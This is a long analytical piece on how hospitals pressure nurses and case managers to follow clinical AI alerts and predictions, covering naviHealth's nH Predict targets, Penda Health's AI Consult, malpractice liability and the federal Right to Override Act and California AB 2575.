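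Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) opens with a case of this pressure. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert flashed for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys couldn't clear that much fluid, so it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

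This is one nurse's account of an event from a few years ago, and the hospital would say only that AI supports its staff's judgement. The alert may even have been right about sepsis, but the treatment that the protocol attached to it was dangerous. Because the protocol had turned a prediction into an order, Hart couldn't question the software without disobeying a colleague. He knew enough to object and was willing to, but he was also lucky that a doctor was within earshot.

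### Too little time to check

Hospitals sometimes respond to false alerts by requiring staff to check every one. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated to Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its AI tools. Whatever the exact share of false alerts, requiring staff to check every alert doesn't give them more time to do it.

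Suppose a nurse's planned work leaves 40 minutes free in a 12-hour shift. Four alerts that take ten minutes each would fill that time. Time for a fifth has to come from a drug round, a break or another patient's care, so she may glance at the screen and pass the alert to the junior doctor. An average for the whole shift would not show this pressure, because alerts can also arrive when she is busy.

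Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls the effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI outputs "verification work", and argues that hospitals tend to add it without removing other work. A nurse who already knows that a patient is getting worse still has to open the alert, look at the data behind it and record whether she agrees. With several tools from different vendors, she may do this more than once for the same patient. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure this work, but it explains why a more accurate model might not make staff less busy.

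Software can also affect how many nurses are available to do the checking. Some hospitals use it to estimate patients' acuity, meaning how ill they are and how many hours of nursing they need. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used such a system, and 69% of those said its measurements didn't match their own assessments. If the software underestimates acuity, the ward gets too few nurses, and those nurses have less time to catch other tools' errors.

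The survey can't show how often that happens, because the union campaigns against the way hospitals are introducing AI, and members who feel strongly may have been more likely to answer. A mismatch also doesn't establish that the nurse was right. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as unusually critical of AI among American unions, but notes that the union doesn't rule out AI that helps its members.

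*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, examines Timpani, another tool that affects staffing. The hospital company HCA Healthcare uses this scheduling system in more than 130 hospitals. The report draws on eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, all members of National Nurses United, and a later workshop with about 60 nurses. According to El Financiero, a psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his site could change the schedules Timpani published. A team in Nashville controlled them, and staff could reach it only through the app.

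HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients need it, and that staff get 98% of their shift preferences. It also said it was unreasonable to judge the tool by the views of 16 people affiliated with a union. Wells and Park accept that they can't say how common the nurses' experiences are. Both accounts may be true, since a manager's power to override a schedule is of little use to a ward nurse who has never heard of it and can't get it used at the weekend.

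### Extra work for disagreeing

Even a nurse with time to check may find that agreeing with the software is less trouble. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38% felt safe overriding AI. The other answers suggest some reasons:

| What nurses reported | Share |
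|---|---|
| Spend more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff | 58% |
| Write extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| Say managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context | 56% |
| Say their employer uses AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| Are less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

With 202 respondents, the 38% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way if the sample were random. TechTarget doesn't report how Black Book chose the nurses, or whether the other 62% felt unsafe or merely unsure. The survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. The answers about paperwork are probably the most reliable, because a nurse knows whether she has to write an explanation, whereas "safe" could refer to her job, her professional licence or the patient.

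A hospital can unintentionally encourage staff to comply with AI alerts. In an invented example, a nurse has looked at a patient and thinks the alert is false. If she dismisses it, she spends three minutes writing down why, and one dismissal in five leads to a 20-minute conversation with her manager. If she follows it, she makes a one-minute call and a doctor spends 15 minutes on the visit.

| | Nurse's time | Doctor's time | Total |
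|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the false alert | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Dismiss it, with the chance of a review | 7 minutes on average | None | 7 minutes, plus the manager's time |
| Dismiss it, with no review | 3 minutes | None | 3 minutes |

Following the alert saves the nurse time, even though dismissing it would save the hospital time. It also keeps her name off a decision that might prove wrong. Modi makes the same point about accountability, arguing that following the AI can feel safer than using one's own judgement when disagreement brings extra documentation or review. This nurse doesn't trust the alert at all, so more training in recognising errors would do little for her, even though an observer might call her behaviour automation bias.

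This doesn't mean hospitals should abolish the reason box. On the figures given earlier, it prevented some dismissals of true alerts and took less than two minutes a night. The manager's review is the bigger problem because it adds four minutes to the average dismissal and none to an acceptance.

In the National Nurses United survey, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge said they couldn't modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images or sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they couldn't change the software's assessment. A hospital may have good reason to lock a score, since editing it could spoil the record of what the model predicted. But it can keep the original score and let nurses add their own assessment beside it, where the doctor will see both.

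### naviHealth's 1% target

The best-documented dispute about pressure to follow an algorithm involves NaviHealth, a company that the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth managed care after hospital stays for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its nH Predict software compared each patient with a database of six million others and estimated how long the patient would need to stay in a nursing home. In an investigation for the news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder who the software predicted would need 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help.

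NaviHealth's case managers ran the software, assembled the medical records and decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. A physician reviewer made the final decision. The three former case managers whom Ross and Herman interviewed were all licensed therapists with long experience in rehabilitation. They were competent to recognise a wrong prediction and had a procedure for saying so.

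Internal documents show that the company also expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. It calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, but this still left little room. One case manager had 27 patients. If the software had predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% allowance would be about four and a half days. A single patient who needed an extra five days would exceed it. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14 days. Patients who left early could offset some of the overrun, so the case manager had a reason to welcome short stays as well as to resist long ones.

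Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her partly for missing it. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. The case manager with 27 patients said her caseload had grown to 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour for each patient, including gathering records, attending meetings and speaking to the family. These staff were therefore both short of time and under pressure to agree, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

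UnitedHealth denies the central claim, and told Ross and Herman that medical directors make adverse coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single measure. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors would look into why a case manager had missed it. Two of the three former employees were anonymous, and three people can't represent the whole workforce. But the company did not deny that the target existed. Even if missing a target only leads to a closer look, that can discourage case managers from disagreeing with the tool, much as a manager's review can discourage nurses from dismissing alerts.

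A physician's final decision is a safeguard only if the physician examines the case. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that another insurer, Cigna, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one claim a second. At naviHealth, the physician also depended on case managers to send up requests for more days. Case managers said that when they dared to make these requests, reviewers refused most of them. After enough refusals, a case manager could reasonably conclude that asking would hurt her figures and not help the patient.

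The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in 2023. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the companies disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections of the nH Predict algorithm. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit had no merit. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. These include information on how it built nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Through the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether it can proceed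 as a class action.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court might therefore decide the case without determining how much the target influenced any one case manager.

The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients did. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 denials that nobody re-examined. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be much lower. HHS OIG, a federal inspectorate, found a similar pattern in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), though that report concerns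 admission to nursing facilities, not length of stay. High reversal rates suggest that many wrong denials got past the staff who were supposed to stop them, but they don't show why.

### Speaking up to a senior colleague

Adam Hart's obstacle was a person with authority over him, not paperwork or a target. Hospitals have tried to deal with that problem since long before clinical AI, and they borrowed the main remedy, crew resource management, from aviation. Airlines began this training after several accidents in the 1970s in which junior crew members noticed a danger but failed to get the captain to act. It teaches crews to share information and challenge one another.

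Medical versions teach teams to hold briefings, use checklists and raise concerns in set phrases. Under the "two-challenge rule", a person whose concern is not properly answered raises it again, and then goes to someone else. Hart could have said, "I'm concerned about fluids because she is on dialysis," repeated it, and then called the doctor himself. Set phrases help because the senior colleague can recognise a safety concern rather than a quarrel, and the junior one doesn't have to find the words under stress.

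The most encouraging evidence on outcomes comes from US hospitals for military veterans. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. Death rates fell by 18% in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 procedures, and by 7% in the others, from 15 to 14. The training may have closed the gap, but unusually high death rates also tend to fall without intervention. The programme also included briefings, checklists and a year of follow-up coaching, so any benefit can't be attributed to speaking up alone.

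A randomised trial had less encouraging results. In *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care in Labor and Delivery*, Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007) assigned 15 hospitals to train their maternity staff or to carry on as usual. Rates of adverse outcomes for mothers and babies did not differ significantly between the two groups. One measure of behaviour did differ significantly, with trained teams beginning an urgent caesarean 21 minutes after deciding on it, compared with 33 minutes in the untrained hospitals. In *Saving Lives*, Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) pooled 129 studies of healthcare team training and found improvements in learning, behaviour at work and results for patients. Many of those studies had no randomised comparison, so the pooled figures may be too favourable.

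These programmes train whole teams in many skills at once. A short course that covers only speaking up seems to achieve less. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomised 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. The workshop made no significant difference to how often or how well they challenged colleagues in the simulation. Afterwards, participants said that the obstacles to speaking up included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected, and that being able to get a second opinion helped.

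None of these trials involved an AI system, and a wrong alert probably makes speaking up harder. If the alert supports the consultant, a junior doctor who disagrees has to challenge both the consultant's opinion and a software output that looks like a measurement. The uncertainty that held the anaesthetists back would also be worse, because she can't ask the software what prompted the alert.

A hospital should therefore expect team training to change some behaviour. Training may also affect outcomes if the hospital trains everyone together and continues the coaching. It should expect little from a one-hour session that teaches nurses to speak up. The charge nurse and the consultant also need to attend, because they have to respond well when challenged. In the hypothetical hospital, they could practise with the same simulated shift as the nurses, playing the person who receives the call.

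How managers respond to staff concerns also matters before a system is adopted. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, questioned a wearable sensor that the hospital wanted to try on her ward. She told Scientific American that leaders saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After piloting the device for about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. In a 2026 survey of nurses, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 40% said that nurses had no meaningful input into the choice of AI tools. Staff who had no say in choosing a tool may also doubt that anyone wants to hear when it fails.

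### What changed at Penda Health

Managers can change how staff respond to an AI system without replacing the software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a clear example at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda carried out the study with OpenAI, which supplied the language model for the tool, AI Consult. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes at set points during a visit and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a possible serious error. The clinician must view a red warning before moving on but can reject it.

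At first, clinicians with the tool left the final warning at red in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in a comparison group for whom the software ran without showing its output. Penda then had respected colleagues champion the tool and explain it to their peers. Managers measured how each clinician used it, gave individual feedback and recognised those who used it well. The share of visits left at red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

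The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly. The improvement in the use of the tool was measured by comparing results before and after, so some of it may come from clinicians getting used to the warnings, and the study can't separate the effects of the champions, the feedback and the recognition. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. Still, a fall of nearly half is large, and it suggests that hospitals shouldn't expect much change if they only install a tool and send staff an email about it.

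All this concerns getting staff to heed good advice, so a hospital that wants them to reject bad advice can't simply copy it. "Left at red" measures disagreement with the software, so a clinician who correctly ignores a wrong red warning makes the clinic's figures worse. Independent physicians reviewed Penda's records, which let Penda check that errors were really falling. Without such a review, a manager who praises people for clearing red warnings is pushing them to agree with the software, as naviHealth's target did, though less forcefully.

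The methods might work for overrides if the hospital changed what it measured. A ward champion could show colleagues a false alert she had dismissed that week and one she should have dismissed but didn't. Feedback could cover both missed errors and unneeded overrides, so that staff couldn't improve their figures by always agreeing with the AI or always overriding it. Nobody has tested this version, and it would take more work than counting red warnings because someone would have to check which alerts were right.

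### What managers can do

Wards need protected time for checking alerts. At ten minutes each, the 30 alerts that six wards produce in a night would take five hours to check. One extra nurse with no assigned patients could do most of this work on a 12-hour shift. If alerts came at random, about three in ten would arrive while the extra nurse was busy with an earlier one, and the ward's own nurse would have to check those. A hospital that can't afford the post could raise the alert threshold or use the system on fewer wards. Both options have drawbacks, and a higher threshold will miss some true cases, but either is more honest than requiring checks that nobody has time to make. Modi recommends removing low-value tasks before a system goes live and spending some of any savings from it on staff.

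Managers shouldn't set targets for agreeing with the AI. On the hypothetical ward, about 20 of every 100 alerts are true, so a nurse with perfect judgement would follow 20 and dismiss 80. If her manager expected her to follow half the alerts, she would have to call a doctor to 30 patients who didn't need one, and those visits would take seven and a half hours. A target for dismissing alerts would be more dangerous. Managers must also avoid indirect targets, such as a league table of override rates or a length-of-stay goal that uses the software's prediction as its baseline.

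Managers still need to review decisions, because staff will wrongly reject some alerts. They can make reviews fairer by randomly selecting equal numbers of accepted and rejected alerts and asking the same questions about both. Nurses are then not singled out just for disagreeing with an alert. Managers also have a chance of finding wrong alerts that staff accepted, which they would miss if they reviewed only overrides.

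Every shift needs a named person to call, and staff need to know that they can go over a senior colleague's head. The hospital's map already allows this, and keeps the more cautious option in force until the consultant answers. That rule doesn't work in Hart's case, because neither option is the cautious one: giving fluids and withholding them can both harm a patient who may have sepsis and whose kidneys are failing. The nurse therefore needs an answer within minutes. The hospital can test whether she would get one by ringing the number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response.

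Finally, managers have to publicly back staff who disagree with the system. Before the alert goes live, the chief nurse and medical director could put in writing that staff may reject it after seeing the patient, that it doesn't replace their judgement, and how the hospital will assess their decisions. Whether the law protects staff if the hospital breaks its word is a separate matter. Backing staff is harder when a nurse dismisses an alert for sound reasons and the patient gets worse anyway. If her manager defends her only when she turns out to be right, her colleagues will learn to override the system only when they are certain, which is rare at the bedside.

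## Liability and protection for staff who override

A nurse who dismisses an alert for a patient who later dies may have to explain her decision to her manager, her professional regulator and a court. All of them will know the outcome, which she didn't know when she decided. In a negligence claim, the family generally has to show that her care fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused the death. It isn't enough to show that she was wrong or disagreed with the software, but the hospital's records will contain a warning, timed to the minute, that she dismissed.

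### Who gets the blame

She can accept or reject the output, and the output can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | Usually no harm. If the patient is harmed anyway, the clinician can cite the advice in her defence | A missed error. The family may blame the clinician for not checking, the hospital for how it used the tool, or the vendor for the output |
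| Clinician rejects | An unneeded override. The clinician is the obvious target, because she dismissed a correct warning | A warranted override. The patient avoids harm and nobody sues, though a manager may object that she broke the protocol |

Courts almost never hear about warranted overrides. In the earlier invented figures for one-click dismissal, 75 of the nurses' 81 dismissals were warranted, so any complaints would come mostly from the other six. A nurse who judged her legal risk by the cases she had heard about would greatly overestimate the danger of overriding.

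Even a warranted override can look like a mistake later. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert caused by a loose probe, and an hour later the patient collapses with a blood clot that nothing in the readings suggested. The alert was false and she was right to dismiss it. But somebody has to check the readings to establish that, and a grieving family will see only that the computer raised an alarm and the nurse turned it off.

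### What mock jurors think

Legal scholars had expected doctors to be held liable for following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how ordinary people judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice. They gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four short scenarios. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The physician's decision harmed the patient in every scenario, and participants then assessed the physician's liability.

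A later paper by some of the same researchers, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), summarises the American evidence as running against the scholars' prediction, with lay jurors more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. However, in the 2021 experiment, accepting advice to give standard care made physicians look less liable, while rejecting non-standard advice and giving standard care instead brought no similar protection.

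A hospital can slightly improve the legal position of a nurse who dismisses a false deterioration alert by changing one sentence of its protocol. If the protocol tells nurses to call a doctor whenever the alert sounds, calling becomes standard care, and a nurse who dismisses the alert has rejected a standard recommendation, the combination that fared worse in the experiment. If it tells them to see the patient and then decide whether to call, both choices are standard.

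The experiment is a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a short text and made their judgments alone, without expert witnesses or other jurors, and they judged physicians rather than nurses. Every scenario ended in harm, so the experiment provides no evidence of how people regard an override that worked. It also predates most people's experience of AI, and jurors who have used a chatbot may trust AI more or less than jurors did in 2021.

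Many countries don't use lay jurors for these cases. Tacconelli and colleagues ran a cross-national randomised trial to find out whether the American pattern held where court-appointed experts determine liability. Experts might be less swayed by a risk score than jurors are, or they might treat a well-validated tool as part of the professional standard.

### "Clinician in the loop"

In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) illustrate the position the table describes with a hypothetical endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. The doctor judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor rejects it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then proves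 right, the delay has harmed the patient and the doctor may be liable.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. They add that many emergency risk scores are developed locally and escape regulation, as do many of the general-purpose language models that doctors use in primary care. With those tools, the doctor's review may be the only independent check.

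Wrong outputs misled participants in both the heart-sound experiment and the Lahore trial, which supports the claim about failsafes. A human check is still worth having, but it is not reliable enough to count as a failsafe.

The claim about responsibility is harder to test. The mock jurors assessed only the physician, so their answers can't show whether a doctor's presence makes people blame the developer less. Responsibility also depends heavily on each country's law and on the contract between vendor and hospital.

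The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this general pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame went to them, although automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they suddenly had to handle.

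The crumple zone idea is useful because it distinguishes who is blamed from who had control. If a nurse had no chance to check a wrong output, or the override control failed, blaming her would put her in the crumple zone. If she checked and didn't recognise the error, it is fair to ask whether a competent colleague would have recognised it with the same screen and the same few minutes. If she recognised the error and followed the output anyway, she bears some responsibility, but how much depends on whether somebody ordered her to comply.

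### Why clinicians should still answer for their decisions

Clinicians often have information that the system lacks. Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, saw a dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol did not take into account. An endocrinologist can move the probe, look at the nodule from another angle and ask about the patient's history. Clinicians' judgement is fallible, but removing it would remove the only protection against errors caused by this missing information.

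Patients also need someone who is accountable to them. A vendor's engineer has never met the patient and can't explain why she isn't having a biopsy. Doctors would have less reason to look carefully if they could avoid responsibility by saying "the computer advised it".

Nurses' unions don't want to give this role up. In the California Nurses Association's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union's president, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense" for patients. She complains that employers want machines to overrule nurses and nurses to stay quiet about it. Her position is compatible with the BMJ argument, because a nurse can answer for her own assessment of a patient without guaranteeing the safety of a product she didn't choose. The disagreement is over what nurses should get in return for taking that responsibility, and two American bills were attempts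 to settle it.

### The federal Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Even so, its text is the most detailed model available for hospitals writing their own rules.

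The bill would require employers that use AI in clinical decisions to adopt a policy that lets health professionals override an output in a timely manner. The professional must judge, "at the time of the override", that it is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Because of that wording, an employer couldn't judge the decision by what happened afterwards. The professional must also act within their scope of practice, so a healthcare assistant couldn't use the bill to cancel a prescription.

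Employers would have to train staff in how to use the system, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and where it may be biased. Like the European literacy duty, the list does not require anyone to test whether the training worked.

Each employer would also set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee would meet at least quarterly, review how the policy is working and suggest improvements. The employer must review the suggestions but doesn't have to accept them, so the committee's power would depend on how much ignoring it would embarrass the employer.

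The policy must prohibit the sharing of "override data" about an identifiable professional. The bill defines this as any data on whether someone followed or departed from the AI's outputs, including data on groups small enough for others to identify their members. For example, if only two nurses work a night shift, the ward's figure could reveal a lot about each of them. naviHealth's figures for each case manager also appear to fit the definition. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether the prohibition covers a manager who looks up the record of a nurse on the same ward.

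The prohibition has exceptions for informing a patient about a decision in their own care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations, so override data could still be used in court. Employers could also keep reviewing the AI's performance.

A separate title bans reprisals against staff who override in line with the policy. It covers dismissal, demotion, retaliatory investigations, heavier work schedules, lost promotions, poor performance reviews and the loss of admitting privileges. This breadth is sensible because a manager who wants to punish a nurse for dismissing alerts is more likely to schedule her for six weekends in a row than to fire her. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations, and a union could file the complaint on a worker's behalf.

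The protection against reprisals covers only overrides, so it would not protect a nurse who reasonably followed an alert that turned out to be false.

### California's AB 2575

Assemblymember Liz Ortega's bill, AB 2575, went further by covering staff who follow an AI output as well as those who reject it, and by changing what companies could argue in court. Ortega described the problem to Capitol Weekly as a "double bind" in which workers get blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it.

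The employment part would have banned retaliation against direct patient care workers for overriding or relying on a clinical decision support system. Workers who faced retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

The other part concerned superseding cause, a defence in which a defendant argues that a later event broke the link between its conduct and the harm. Suppose the deterioration alert gives a bleeding patient a falsely low score, the nurse relies on it, and the patient dies. A vendor could argue that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, so the vendor owes nothing. The bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from making that argument.

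The bill wouldn't have made the nurse immune. Its April 2026 version still let defendants present evidence about other people's share of the fault, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2575* (2026). Suppose a jury awards the family $1 million and finds the vendor 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the nurse 20%. A successful superseding-cause defence would have cut the vendor's share to zero. The bill would have prevented that, but the vendor could still have argued that the nurse's share should be 40%.

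According to the same analysis, California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without AB 2575, a company can still try to put the whole blame on the person who didn't stop the system, which would make that person a moral crumple zone.

### Supporters and opponents

The California Nurses Association and the state's federation of labour unions sponsored the bill, and consumer and privacy groups supported it. Hospitals, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed it, and the medical association signed the same letters as the hospitals. The bill would have protected doctors' own judgement, but many doctors also run practices that would have had to comply with it.

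In *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a California Hospital Association letter to senators, a coalition objected that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override an AI output without review or supervision. It said a hospital could become liable for using peer review or discipline to respond to a clinician's error, and would have no way to deal with a harmful override. It also said that rules on disclosing how each tool works would create too much paperwork for staff, and that the fixed cost of compliance would fall hardest on hospitals serving poor communities.

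The objection about peer review is serious, because a nurse who repeatedly dismisses true alerts endangers patients, and her hospital has to be able to retrain her or take her off the ward. After the April amendments, the text partly met this objection by banning only retaliation "based solely on" an override or on reliance, and by leaving the worker's duty to meet the standard of care unchanged. Ortega told Capitol Weekly that she also planned to clarify that employers could still discipline staff for other reasons. "Unrestrained" therefore seems too strong. But a cautious hospital lawyer might still have advised managers not to act on a bad override, which would have been a real drawback.

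The coalition's letter also states that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility", which is hard to reconcile with its main objection. A nurse who is fully responsible for what happens after an alert needs protection that does not depend on her employer's goodwill if she rejects it.

By the end of August, the bill no longer contained the disclosure rules. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) lists only additions to the Civil Code and the Labor Code, whereas the disclosure rules would have gone into the Health and Safety Code. The bill that reached the governor was mostly about retaliation and lawsuits. Some legislators were still concerned about the cost of enforcement because the Labor Commissioner's office had estimated its costs at $3 million to $7 million a year.

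Hospital and physician associations took a different view of AB 1979, the new law that protects clinicians' independent judgement. They were neutral on it, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language news report. A hospital association spokesman said in the report that clinicians should keep the final decision about patient care. Employers could apparently accept a duty to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, but not a state official deciding whether they had punished someone for using it.

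### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions took the veto calmly, having won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered its "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

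Both problems are real. An employer can nearly always find a second reason for discipline. If a nurse dismissed an alert and also filed her notes late that week, the hospital could say it disciplined her for both, and the discipline would no longer be based solely on the override. The legislature had added "solely" in April, in amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns, and the word then became one of the grounds for rejecting the bill. The federal bill uses "because" instead, which protects more workers but leaves more open to dispute.

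The second problem follows from the first. Finding out whether a hospital punished a nurse for overriding or for poor care requires judging the care, and an office that mainly handles disputes about pay and working conditions isn't equipped to do that. It could take advice from the nursing board, though, and a revised bill could say so.

| | Federal S. 2997 | California AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects staff who override | Yes | Yes |
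| Protects staff who follow the AI | Not in its ban on reprisals | Yes |
| Requires training and a staff committee | Yes | No |
| Limits sharing of individual override data | Yes | No |
| Stops companies from using a failure to override as a complete defence | No | Yes |
| Who handles complaints of reprisal | Labor Department | Labor Commissioner |
| Outcome | Referred to committee | Vetoed |

From 1 July 2027, California staff will get some protection from another law, SB 947, which covers software that employers use to score or classify workers. According to Holland & Knight, a hospital won't be able to discipline or dismiss anyone on the software's output alone, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as supervisors' reviews. If a dashboard ranks nurses by how often they reject alerts, the hospital can't dismiss a nurse solely for a low ranking. But SB 947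 doesn't protect the override itself, and a supervisor who dislikes overrides could supply the other evidence.

### What an employer can promise without a new law

A hospital can adopt most of these protections now. It can also avoid the trouble over "solely" by asking, whenever it reviews a decision, whether it would have disciplined the nurse for the same assessment and action if there had been no alert. If it would have, the discipline concerns her care, but otherwise the hospital is punishing her for disagreeing with software.

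The core of the policy can be one sentence, such as "Nobody will face discipline for accepting or rejecting an AI output after assessing the patient, acting within their role and recording a reason." Invented cases show how it would work on the wards.

| What the nurse did | Result | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the patient, found a loose probe, dismissed the alert and tapped "faulty reading" | The patient collapsed an hour later from an unrelated clot | Yes |
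| Dismissed three alerts from the desk without seeing anyone | All three were false | No |
| Saw the patient, was unsure, followed the alert and called the doctor | The alert was false, and the doctor lost 15 minutes | Yes |
| Knew that the treatment in the protocol was dangerous for this patient, and gave it because a senior colleague insisted | The patient was harmed | Not automatically, and the review must include the colleague |

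The second nurse isn't protected, even though she was right every time. If the hospital protected nurses for lucky guesses, it would soon have to punish them for unlucky ones, and they would again be judged by results. The hospital should make one exception. If the records show that she had four patients in trouble at once and couldn't leave the desk, the fault lies in the staffing.

Somebody with clinical knowledge has to apply the test, as the governor's point about the Labor Commissioner suggests. A nurse from another ward could review nurses' decisions and a doctor could review doctors', with a staff representative present. The line manager shouldn't review a decision alone, since she may have given the order that the nurse refused.

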